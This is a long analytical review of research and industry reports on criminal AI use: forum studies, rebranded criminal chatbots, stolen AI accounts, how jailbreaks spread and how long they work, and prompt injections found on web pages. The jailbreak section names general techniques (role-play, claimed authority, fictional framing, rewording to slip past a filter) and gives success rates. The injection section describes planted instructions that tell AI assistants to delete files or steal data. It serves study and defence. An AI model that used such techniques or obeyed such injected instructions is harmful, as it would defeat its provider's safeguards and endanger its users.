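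The 2026 update is less balanced. The researchers extended the collection to 175,290 threads, up to 10 July 2026, but closely read only 575 of the newer ones. The LLM had flagged 548 of these (95 per cent). This sample is weak evidence for their main finding about 2026, the rush to use Claude for coding, because a classifier for detecting AI coding selected most of it. However, their keyword counts, which don't depend on the classifier, also show mentions of Claude rising rapidly in early 2026.

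Some studies rely on much less text. The 2025 study that Help Net Security described covered 163 threads from 21 forums, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 people. That averages fewer than eight threads per forum and about 1.4 messages per person, which is enough to identify the topics people discuss but not to estimate how common each one is.

### What the providers can see

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, so they don't have to rely on criminals' boasts and can observe those who never post on a forum. But a company sees only its own accounts, so it can't observe someone who runs an open-weight model at home. It often can't tell what a user did with an answer, and when a criminal uses a stolen account, the activity appears to be the owner's. Better detection also raises the number of accounts a company bans, even if abuse stays the same.

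Outsiders can rarely check what the companies report. For example, Hughes and colleagues mention an Anthropic paper about cyber-espionage groups that used coding assistants to run ordinary hacking tools on a larger scale, and a rebuttal suggesting that these attempts often failed. Readers can't resolve the disagreement without the underlying records.

Companies that host other people's chatbots can miss publicly visible abuse. *Malla*, by Lin and colleagues, describes a seller who kept a demonstration of a criminal service on one hosting site from July 2023 to March 2024, in breach of the site's rules. The researchers reported their findings to the site in November 2023, but 87 of the 125 malicious projects they had found there were still available the following March. A low number of removals is therefore poor evidence that there is little abuse.

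### Other languages, closed forums and private chats

*Crime VIP* (Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2026) reports that CrimeBB is mostly in English and that, as of 2025, all its forums were open. Members of closed forums have to pay or get an invitation, so they are likely to be more committed and more skilled, and they may feel safer talking about crime. To help fill the gap, the researchers released a longer copy of the Russian and English forum they had already studied, with 1.3 million posts up to August 2025.

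Collecting the data took five years. The researchers had only one account, supplied by a company that wishes to remain anonymous, and a ban would have ended the project. Their program had to browse at a human pace, because a member who opens one ten-year-old thread after another looks suspicious. By the time it finished its first pass, so many new posts had appeared that it had to start again. Data collected this slowly will often be out of date when the subject changes every few months.

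The researchers couldn't enter the board reserved for privileged members, because other members must vouch and vote for anyone who joins. Some posts elsewhere stay hidden until a member has posted often enough. The researchers' ethics rules forbade them from posting, so they couldn't gain access to the board or the hidden posts. The hidden posts make up only about 0.5 per cent of the collection, but they could be disproportionately important.

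Researchers can also miss material because of the language it is written in. Mischinger and colleagues machine-translated the forum's Russian text into English, grouped the titles and opening posts by topic, and compared the topics across the two languages. They call topics found in only one language "pockets of knowledge". Members also use slang, including ordinary words with a second meaning, which keyword searches miss and machine translation may render literally. Hughes and colleagues' 13 search terms would miss a Russian thread that calls a chatbot a *нейросеть* (neural network), unless someone in the thread also names a product.

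Neither study of the closed forum was designed to measure AI use. Researchers still don't know whether its members benefit more from AI than people on open forums do, but academics can now apply for the data and find out.

Private chats are even harder to study. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, argue that forum members now know outsiders are collecting their posts and have moved their most useful conversations elsewhere. In June 2026 a forum member said that people were selling cheap jailbreak prompts through Telegram. ZeroFox, a security company, found no Telegram offers of a jailbreak for Anthropic's newest models, although it saw offers involving Claude 4.6. Perhaps nobody was selling one, or the sellers were using a channel that ZeroFox couldn't see.

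### Consent, quotations and payment

Hughes and colleagues couldn't ask everyone on the forums for consent. The British Society of Criminology's guidelines allow researchers to study publicly accessible online communities without it, particularly if they study collective behaviour rather than individuals. The team's department approved the project on that basis. The researchers didn't name the forums or try to identify anyone, and they ran the LLM on their own computers so that no posts went to an outside company.

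They also altered every quotation, because anyone could search for the exact words and find who wrote them. This protects forum members, but readers can't check the original wording. The complaint that "forums are inherently human", for example, may not be exactly what the member wrote.

Researchers who study a closed forum can't argue that its posts are public. Mischinger and colleagues collected posts from one without telling the gatekeeper who let them in, because doing so would have ended their access. An ethics board approved this. The researchers share the data only with academics who agree not to identify members, and argue that criminals can already get the same knowledge from the forums.

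Bossi and colleagues went further and deceived people directly, using an LLM system that posed as an ordinary forum member and asked questions designed to draw out information about attacks. It took part in 104 live conversations and posted 213 messages, and nobody accused it of being a bot. In a separate test with 20 matched pairs of threads, the threads it joined gained an average of 3.85 more pieces of threat information over a week than their matches. Unlike scraping, which copies existing posts, the system got people to disclose things they might have kept to themselves. It also creates a problem for other researchers, who will collect the bot's questions if they scrape those forums later.

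Researchers usually have to pay criminals to find out what a criminal service delivers. In *Malla*, Lin and colleagues worked out rules for this with their university's ethics board. They always asked for a free sample first, bought only if the seller refused, and did not try to identify sellers. They got samples of nine of the 14 services, two free and seven paid for. Three other sellers took their money and sent nothing, and another grew suspicious of their questions and refused to sell. Their tests therefore cover only services whose sellers delivered something and didn't suspect the buyer, which probably makes the market look more honest than it is.

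## Services sold as criminal AI, and resold access to ordinary models

Criminal chatbots are usually a well-known company's model under another name, with some added instructions, though sellers often advertise them as their own models. Investigators who bought these services, read their code or watched their network traffic have found GPT-3.5, Grok, Gemini and Mistral. Some sellers take the money and deliver nothing. Other traders openly sell accounts for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, many of them stolen, and demand for those accounts rose sharply in 2026.

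### What the first services were made of

For *Malla*, Lin and colleagues studied 14 criminal services. All were advertised as able to write malicious code, and most also as able to produce phishing emails and fake websites. Eight charged a monthly fee, from about $65 to $199. The researchers made ten payments, three of which got them nothing, and obtained nine services in all to examine.

Source code, network traffic or a hosting page revealed the model behind four of the nine services. BadGPT and XXXGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models that answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. CodeGPT and MakerGPT relied on jailbreak prompts.

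The last three services, DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, ran in ways that hid the underlying model, so the researchers tried to identify it from its writing. They repeatedly gave six candidate models the same 20 requests for malicious code, with varying amounts of randomness, and collected 15,114 answers whose source they knew. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its text and code, then trained a neural network to tell which model had written it. On answers held back from training, the network was right about 87 per cent of the time when it named a model (its precision), and it recognised about 87 per cent of the answers that came from each model (its recall).

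The classifier matched DarkGPT to an older OpenAI model, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT to an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. A classifier like this always picks one of its six candidates, even if the service uses a different model. These results are believable because they agreed with other evidence. For example, EscapeGPT's network traffic contained the name of GPT-3.5.

Sellers who rent a model also depend on its supplier. When OpenAI retired its two older models on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. BadGPT and EscapeGPT became unreachable when their websites closed. By March 2024 only four of the nine services still worked, but 24 of the 25 advertisements for criminal services were still up, so a count of advertisements would have included many services that no longer worked.

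Buyers could also have got much the same output for free. Lin and colleagues found 96 public jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-3.5, used them to request malicious code, and compared the results with code from five of the paid services. On average, each service's code resembled code from the jailbreaks more than code from the other services. In one case the two programs were identical except for the comments.

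The 198 free projects the researchers found on the public websites Poe and FlowGPT also competed with the paid services. Most used GPT-3.5, and 184 could produce malicious code. FlowGPT's counters showed that the malicious projects there were used an average of 10,603 times, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects. A few very popular projects could account for the high average, and many of the uses may have been out of curiosity.

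The researchers reported these projects to both platforms. Poe asked for the projects' names, but most of the projects stayed up. FlowGPT didn't reply, and 86 per cent of the reported projects there were still available in March 2024. The researchers had no clear evidence that any projects disappeared because of their report.

### How well they worked

To test quality, Lin and colleagues took 31 requests from the sellers' own advertisements, which presumably showed the products at their best, and made each request three times. About two-thirds of EscapeGPT's answers to requests for malicious code contained code that compiled, a basic check that it could run, compared with 5 per cent for XXXGPT. A higher price did not mean better quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and scored 22 per cent, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and scored 57 per cent.

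WolfGPT wrote the best phishing emails. All of them were readable and two-thirds got past a spam filter, apparently because they were short and contained fewer suspicious words. XXXGPT and MakerGPT produced no readable phishing emails. BadGPT, CodeGPT and MakerGPT failed to produce a phishing website for 80 per cent of the requests, even though their sellers advertised them for that purpose.

The researchers also submitted the working code to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus scanners, and the scanners flagged almost none of it. Two security professionals then examined 30 of the unflagged programs and found that 26 were malicious. Some deleted files, for example, and others stole browser cookies. But getting new code past a scanner is only one of an attacker's problems, and these tests don't show whether the code would have achieved anything on a victim's computer.

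In a harder test, the researchers asked the nine services for code to exploit two known flaws in a program for running call centres, because the sellers' advertisements had shown requests for the same code. They installed the vulnerable program and tried the code on it. Of the 50 attempts, 22 compiled and none worked. Only five contained an attack of the right general type. Most of the others just printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it.

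The researchers then ran these programs, and others written for a third flaw, against training software that deliberately contains many simple weaknesses, and seven of the 39 succeeded. The services could therefore reproduce a textbook attack but couldn't adapt one to a real program.

They also tested whether the services' phishing emails would fool people by showing nine emails each to 83 adults in the United States, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The emails came from a pool of 30 written by the services, 30 phishing emails from before GPT-3.5 and 30 genuine ones. Participants recognised 78 per cent of the services' emails as phishing, against 69 per cent of the older phishing emails. The gap was wider for websites, at 73 against 58 per cent.

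These results suggest that in 2023 a criminal would have done better to copy an old phishing email than to buy a new one. But the comparison is partly unfair because the two sets of emails used different kinds of scam. About 77 per cent of the services' emails urgently demanded personal information, which many people know to distrust, while only 30 per cent of the older emails did. The other older emails mostly invited the reader to call a number or open an attachment. The kind of scam may therefore explain why the services' emails did worse, and a more careful user could have asked for a better kind. The participants were also looking for phishing, and wrongly suspected nearly four in ten of the genuine emails.

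Finally, Lin and colleagues looked for the services' output in real attacks. They found no close match among 71 phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing pages reported since November 2022, and no earlier reports of the malicious code the services generated. This is only weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because an LLM rarely writes the same text twice, and even a slightly different request would have produced different text.

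### WormGPT and its imitators

WormGPT went on sale in the summer of 2023 as a chatbot without ChatGPT's restrictions. Its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, soon began adding some. In early August the programmer told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service was becoming "a more controlled environment", after customers tried to use it for ransomware and phishing. One of its creators shut it down that month, according to Malwarebytes' *Jailbroken AIs are helping cybercriminals to hone their craft* (2025). The closure announcement gave media pressure as the reason.

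Lin and colleagues estimated WormGPT's income from public records of payments to two cryptocurrency addresses it used. The addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That is good income for two months of one programmer's work, but very little for a product that newspapers around the world were treating as a new kind of threat.

We can infer less from the total about whether customers were satisfied. WormGPT's website was one of the three that took the researchers' money and sent nothing, and other buyers made the same complaint. Some payments also arrived after the announced closure. The researchers say the amounts were consistent with the seller's prices, but the 57 payments in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, averaged only about $27 each, while a month's subscription cost €109. A website selling WormGPT was still open in June 2024, about ten months after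 the service closed.

By then other sellers were using the name. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that Cato Networks, a security company, had examined later products called WormGPT and concluded that they ran on xAI's Grok and a Mistral model. Cato's researchers told The Record that these were adaptations of existing models, not models built from scratch. Someone who read about WormGPT in 2023 and bought it in 2025 would have got a different model from different sellers.

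Cato reached a similar conclusion about Nytheon AI, a collection of services for criminals that was advertised on Telegram and a Russian forum. According to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, it combined several legitimate models with a long set of instructions to ignore their makers' rules. The seller of Xanthorox advertised it as a private, custom-built AI for malware and phishing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google then disabled the accounts it had identified.

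The seller of DIG AI, by contrast, openly said that it was based on a version of ChatGPT. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* describes the tool's output as good enough for practical use. But the seller's modest claim is no better as evidence than a bolder one would be, because a small-time seller could use a free open model and call it ChatGPT, a name customers know.

### The services of 2026

Kommersant reported that Positive Technologies and ITMO University had found an ordinary Mistral model in the leaked code of a "hacking AI". Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026) adds that the tool's advertised automatic port scanning, which looks for openings in a network, was fake, as was its virus generator.

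Only about 5 per cent of the service's registered users had paid. That figure is more trustworthy than those on sellers' websites, which are meant to impress customers, but it covers just one service. Positive Technologies sells security products but had no obvious commercial reason to make this service look useless. Antipov says in *ИИ в кибербезе*, a post on the company's investor blog, that the study, written by about 50 people, treated the claims of darknet sellers and security vendors with equal scepticism.

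Kriminal is a more professional product, with a free plan, four paid ones from $12.99 to $99 a month, and separate charges for extras such as compiling a dossier on a person. It uses a jailbreak to run on other companies' models, although its seller advertises it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". In *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the security company ThreatDown reported that the code Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser named the suppliers and linked to the pages where the operators top up their credit. Grok was the main model for all chats, and a separate company supplied access to models from Mistral and Meta.

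When the researchers asked the chatbot which model it was, it also answered Grok. This is weak evidence on its own, because LLMs can be wrong about what they are and an operator can instruct one to give any answer. It supports the code's evidence about the company but not about the version, since the code listed versions of Grok 3 and the chatbot answered Grok 4. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude as the model for long documents, but Todd points out that the code didn't show how Kriminal got access to Claude, and that the chatbot's answers didn't confirm that Claude was used.

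Kriminal's website claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, but nobody has verified either number. If both are right, the average user had sent about eight messages, while even the cheapest paid plan allowed about 200 a month. That would suggest that many people tried the free version and left.

ThreatDown thinks this kind of service is dangerous because anyone with $12.99 can use a leading company's AI, and hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the business. The second argument is only partly convincing, because xAI supplied the main model and banning the account would interrupt the service, at least until the operators opened another or switched models. As for the danger, the investigation established whose model answered the questions but didn't test whether the exploits and dossiers were any good.

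Luciferus, an uncensored AI product, appeared on a hacking forum on 24 August 2026. The seller, who had 21 posts on the forum, claimed that it ran on their own model with 120 billion parameters, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that prices on the forum ranged from $35 to $75 a month, while the product's own website charged from $22 to about $47.

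Sophos then made one malware request on the cheapest plan, for a simple program that would let an attacker control someone else's computer. Luciferus returned an explanation in Russian followed by code. It therefore answers at least some requests that mainstream models would refuse, but nobody ran the code to see whether it works. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes such a service as lowering the technical barrier to cybercrime, but one untested program is weak evidence for that claim.

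MessiahGPT, also from August 2026, is known only from its seller's claims. Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, reports that Trellix found advertisements offering help with ransomware, phishing kits and malware. An article about the same research, republished by Red Sky Alliance, gives MessiahGPT as an example of "purpose-built criminal models". It may be purpose-built, but sellers also said this about Xanthorox and Kriminal.

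| Service | What investigators found | What the seller claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked "hacking AI" | An ordinary Mistral model; over 4,000 registered users, about 200 of them paying | Port scanning and a virus generator, neither of which existed |
| Kriminal | Grok as the main model; quality of the answers not tested | No jailbreak of another company's model, which was false; 2,300 active users, unverified |
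| Luciferus | One request for malware answered; code not run; possibly built on Qwen | Its own model with 120 billion parameters, unverified |
| MessiahGPT | Advertisements only | Ransomware, phishing kits and malware, unverified |

Even a wrapper could be worth paying for if it came with useful tools, because the tools would matter more than the model. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes sellers who advertise chatbots connected to programs that send email, scan websites for weaknesses or check stolen card numbers. But these are also sellers' claims, and the leaked service had advertised a scanner that did not exist.

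### Stolen and discounted accounts

A criminal can also buy direct access to a capable model. An ordinary subscription to ChatGPT or Claude costs up to $200 a month and links the customer to a payment method. Buying someone else's account is cheaper and avoids that link, but the model's safeguards remain, so the buyer must either keep to requests it will answer anyway or find a jailbreak.

Some of these accounts come from malware that copies saved logins from a victim's computer. The thief may not need a password, because a website gives the browser a session token after someone logs in, and anyone who copies that token may be able to use the account until the token expires. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined a batch of stolen data that contained such tokens for AI services. Thousands of them were in a common format called JSON Web Tokens, and nearly 18 per cent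 of those also contained readable personal information such as names and phone numbers. The buyer of an AI account can therefore also get information useful for phishing its owner.

SecurityBrief US reports that, according to Google's researchers, some thieves now also look for the settings files of AI coding assistants. These files can contain API keys in plain text, and a company's key may allow far more use than one person's subscription.

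Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that this kind of theft had increased markedly during the year, as 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) reports. The largest discount his team found was 97 per cent, which would cut the price of a $200 subscription to $6. Hultquist worries that attackers can then use expensive AI for much less than defenders pay.

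The largest discounts probably aren't typical. Techzine mentions another campaign in which sellers charged 40 to 60 per cent less than retail. Sellers who promise to replace banned accounts have to obtain more accounts than they sell, and a very cheap account may not last long.

Sophos saw two newcomers to underground marketplaces offer cheap access to several models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Buyers quickly showed interest, and other members endorsed the sellers. Red Sky Alliance reports that Trellix saw a member of a Russian-speaking forum buying Claude session tokens in bulk. A bulk buyer is more likely to be reselling access than looking for help with a phishing email.

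Other thieves take computing power instead of accounts. They break into a company's cloud servers, install an open-weight model and leave the company to pay for running it, much as earlier thieves used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. This also prevents AI companies from seeing their requests. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a group linked to China of doing this. In a separate case in April 2026, an attacker used an exposed access code to rent powerful processors at a victim's expense. Hultquist thinks this is a good time for such thieves because many companies are still working out how much AI they need and may not find a sudden rise in computing costs suspicious.

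### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented case of resold access involved image generation. In December 2024 Microsoft asked a court in Virginia to let it seize the infrastructure of ten unnamed people. Microsoft said they had used stolen API keys to sell access to its AI services. CyberScoop reports that customers used this access to make thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

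According to SecurityWeek, the group started with login details that others had carelessly left in public places. Microsoft divides its members into creators, who built the tools for misusing the AI services; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. Customers got access to a model, a way past its safeguards, and instructions for using both. The images were often sexual images of celebrities, and Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* says the complaint also describes misogynistic ones.

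Microsoft seized a website, and the court documents became public in January 2025. Some of the group's members responded by publishing the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, while other suspected members emailed Microsoft to blame one another, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. In February the company named four alleged developers, living in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the aim of naming them was to stop them, continue dismantling the operation and deter others.

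In the amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that one of the four had access to and control over a website, some code repositories and stolen keys for Microsoft's services. These are one side's allegations in a civil case, but Microsoft runs the service the group is accused of misusing, so it has records that outside researchers don't. The emails in which suspected members blamed each other also suggest that Microsoft had found at least some of the right people.

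### What buyers seem to want

Security Affairs' *Google* summarises Google's finding that most criminals can't build their own models and so rely on established services such as Gemini. That explains why sellers repackage ordinary models, but not why customers pay for the repackaged version when the original is for sale on the same forums, often at a steep discount.

According to SecurityBrief US, Google says that demand for accounts with Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor and Devin rose sharply in 2026, and that average marketplace prices more than doubled during the year. If specialised criminal models were much better for crime, criminals would have little reason to compete for ordinary accounts. The most likely explanation is that many of them want a strong general model at a low price, and either don't need help that it would refuse or know how to get round the refusals.

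But the price rise may have other causes. AI companies may be banning stolen accounts faster, which would make working ones scarcer. Sellers may also be offering more of the expensive plans, which would raise the average price even if no plan cost more. And some buyers of discounted accounts may be students or programmers who don't want to pay full price.

Sellers of criminal chatbots can also create demand for accounts. A wrapper needs a model behind it, so its operator normally pays for every message a customer sends. An operator with stolen keys pays nothing and can open a new account with each key. Security Affairs reports that attackers need stolen keys to misuse AI on a large scale. Some of the money spent on stolen access may therefore come indirectly from people who think they are buying a specialised criminal model.

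There is still some demand for criminal chatbots. WormGPT took in $28,325, about 200 people paid for the leaked Mistral wrapper, and new services keep appearing. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point says such products mean "you don't need to be a professional now". Chester Wisniewski of Sophos says scammers often target would-be scammers, especially novices who depend on other people's scripts.

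Both could be right about different products, since Luciferus did answer a request for malware and the leaked service sold tools that didn't exist. But novices are the customers least able to tell the difference before they pay. Sophos found that more experienced forum members were already sceptical of WormGPT and FraudGPT in 2023. They also have cheaper options, such as buying a stolen account or following the advice that Lin and colleagues saw forum members sharing on building a substitute for a paid criminal chatbot.

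## How jailbreaks and prompt injections circulate, and how long they work

In 2023 people openly shared jailbreaks for months, and many of the jailbreaks worked until the provider released a new version of its model. By 2025 members of criminal forums were complaining that a jailbreak rarely lasted more than a week. Forum members hardly discuss prompt injection, although researchers have found thousands of injected instructions on public web pages, mostly placed there by the sites' own operators.

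### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the early spread of jailbreaks. The title comes from a famous jailbreak that told ChatGPT to play a character free of all rules. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six groups on the chat app Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. None of these sources was a criminal forum. Of the prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts.

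The count of 1,405 jailbreaks may include duplicates, because the totals for the 14 sources add up to exactly that number. Either no jailbreak appeared word for word in two sources, or the researchers counted some more than once. Jailbreaks made up 9 per cent of the prompts collected, but this doesn't measure their share of all shared prompts, because on the largest Reddit forum the researchers collected only posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks.

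Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79 per cent shared only one. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, with an average of nine each. The most active account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on Discord over about eight months, and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Shen and colleagues report finding 131 clusters of similar jailbreak prompts, which they call "jailbreak communities". They compared every pair of prompts by how many characters would have to change to turn one into the other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used software to group them. Each cluster is therefore roughly one jailbreak and its variants. About 120 of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts and seven sources and lasted 208 days.

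The larger clusters asked the model to play a role, claimed special authority or set the request in a fictional world, and often combined these broad techniques. Sophos still found role-play on criminal forums in 2026, along with gradual persuasion over several messages.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The oldest large cluster began on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and its variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Another cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, possibly because members had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, where developers might notice them.

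Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks in the collection. From September, more than 75 per cent came from websites. Shen and colleagues see this as a change in people's habits. But one site, FlowGPT, supplied 405 of the 509 website jailbreaks, so much of the change may reflect that site's success. Visitors could also use a jailbreak on FlowGPT through a ready-made chatbot, without seeing or copying it.

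### How well the shared prompts worked

To test the jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions in each of 13 areas restricted by OpenAI's rules, 390 in all. They chose five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest clusters and asked every question five times with each one. They did this with six models, collecting 107,250 responses from each. Another LLM judged whether each response answered the question. In a test on 400 responses, it agreed with human labels about 90 per cent of the time, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. A response could count as a success without being correct or useful to a criminal.

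GPT-3.5 answered 41 per cent of the questions without any jailbreak. Many of these asked for legal advice, financial advice or campaign material, which OpenAI's rules restricted but the model usually supplied. The jailbreaks made a much bigger difference to questions about crime. An average jailbreak raised the share of fraud questions answered from 0.7 to 63 per cent, and the share of malware questions from 9 to 64 per cent. The best jailbreaks raised both to 100 per cent.

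For political campaigning, the average jailbreak reduced the share from 97 to 90 per cent. The researchers found that this was mainly because some jailbreaks were badly designed. For example, one gave the model a sexual role, and the model then refused to write campaign emails because they were unrelated to that role.

Most of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were meant for GPT-3.5, but jailbreaks written for ChatGPT often worked on other companies' models. The best got Google's PaLM 2 to answer 91 per cent of the questions. If one provider blocks a jailbreak, people may therefore still be able to use it on another provider's model.

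Shen and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks spread while others soon disappear. Effectiveness can be only part of the explanation, because the 129 prompts they tested from smaller clusters had an average success rate of 64 per cent on GPT-3.5, compared with 69 per cent for the large clusters. Many of the jailbreaks that disappeared within weeks probably still worked. They may have disappeared because too few people had seen them or because their creators lost interest.

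### What stops a jailbreak working

People can keep sharing a jailbreak long after it has stopped working. Shen and colleagues report that one of the most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days, and that the 11 largest clusters of similar prompts lasted between 68 and 280 days. These figures measure how long people kept posting a jailbreak or its variants, not how long it worked. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that the security company Bitsight, in monitoring between July 2025 and July 2026, found a free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023 still on offer.

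Shen and colleagues tried the same 55 jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5 to see how long they worked. The table gives the share of questions that each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June version made almost no difference, so a jailbreak from January could have worked for five months or more. The November version stopped most jailbreaks. By then, someone using an average jailbreak was much less likely to get an answer than someone who asked the question without one.

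The November version even refused to do simple sums when the request included one of the blocked jailbreaks, so it was apparently reacting to the jailbreak itself rather than to the harmful question. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. They found that small changes in wording could often get past it, and raised the success rate of the best jailbreak from 48 to as much as 86 per cent. Finding a rewording that did better than the original usually took fewer than ten attempts.

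A provider can therefore block a particular text without fixing the weakness behind it, which gives people a reason to keep making variants. This also makes it hard to define how long a jailbreak lasts. The original may stop working while a slightly different version still works, and the original can keep working for anyone who still has access to the old model. The researchers could test all three model versions because OpenAI still offered them to programmers.

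Separate filters that check requests or answers for harmful content helped less. Shen and colleagues tried three, and the best reduced the average jailbreak success rate by only nine percentage points, though it cut the rate for the most effective jailbreak by 43 points.

### From months to days

By late 2024, forum members were finding it much harder to find a working jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues report widespread frustration from then on, and say that methods usually lasted "a week or a few days". However, many members said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had weaker safeguards than its American competitors.

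This evidence isn't directly comparable with the 2023 study, because Shen and colleagues tested prompts on fixed versions of a model, while Hughes and colleagues read what people said about their own attempts. Forum members may give up on a jailbreak that would still work with a small change. Members with a reliable jailbreak also have good reason to keep it private, so the ones people discuss openly may be those that fail soonest.

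The decline is more believable, though, because some members then turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, and jailbreaks for the mainstream models became more elaborate. In the second quarter of 2026, one member described a method that needed two companies' models and specialist software. Few beginners could follow such instructions, and a change to any one part could break the method.

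The decline is mainly in jailbreaks that people can copy. Skilled attackers can still write new ones, but someone who depends on other people's prompts has to keep searching for replacements. Stevens reports that users are now moving from fixed prompts to repeatable routines, which retry failed requests and test several models. If these routines are reliable and easy to share, it will matter much less that each prompt works only briefly.

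### Free prompts and paid ones

Jailbreaks are hard to sell because buyers can repost them, and each new user makes it more likely that the provider will notice and block them. Many are also free. According to Stevens, much of the early material was unverified and often didn't work, so buyers had good reason to be suspicious.

People still offer jailbreaks for sale on Telegram, reportedly at low prices. According to ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, a Telegram user claimed on 8 June 2026 to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, but gave no prices. ZeroFox doesn't report testing any of them or finding anyone who had bought one. The user's claim is evidence that people advertise jailbreaks, but not that the jailbreaks work or make their sellers much money.

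New models attract attention immediately. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the next day a Russian-speaking forum member claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics. The member shared the jailbreak for free, with a demonstration and an explanation. Giving it away could still be profitable, because being first to jailbreak a famous new model can earn a member a reputation that helps them sell other things later. That also gives members a reason to exaggerate. Another member was still asking whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on the new models.

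Three days after the release, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5. A Russian buyer could therefore have lost the use of a jailbreak even if Anthropic had not blocked it.

If prompts expire quickly, someone who can keep writing new ones is worth more than any single prompt. This may partly explain the forum advertisements Sophos has seen for prompt engineers, though these recruits may also write prompts for ordinary tasks that need no jailbreak.

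### Injected instructions on public web pages

Prompt injection is easier to measure because some of the planted instructions are on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 copy of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of such attacks. The search found 27,860 matches, but many were in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. The researchers checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

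The researchers call the practice widespread, but they found it on only about one page in 124,000. They found about 3,300 more injections through two search engines for internet-connected computers, bringing the total to nearly 15,400. These extra cases help show what people do but not how common the practice is, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched their search phrases.

In the main collection, website operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the injections. A further 17.6 per cent were in material that others had supplied to the site, such as job advertisements, and 1.8 per cent were in users' comments. The operators' share is high partly because an operator can add the same line to thousands of pages at once. Operators were responsible for injections on 179 of the 285 websites, or 63 per cent, and commenters on 81.

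Many website operators wanted to protect their content from AI companies or to detect bots. Others wanted models to speak well of them. The most common type of injection was an instruction to abandon the task and produce random numbers, which is disruptive but hardly criminal. People often copied each other's injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the total.

Most of the injections failed. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing them. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8 per cent of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept more of its original structure, the rate was 0.2 to 1.1 per cent. A low success rate could still be worthwhile for an attacker who reaches many models at almost no cost, if a successful injection does something valuable.

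Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, messages telling AI systems to stay away, and advice on how to summarise a page. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some tried to make an AI assistant delete the files on its user's computer. Google thought most of these were also experiments or pranks. On the pages it searched, it saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

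Google reported that the number of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't give the totals, so the number may still be very small. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI systems, which fits the increase but could mislead readers about how many traps there are.

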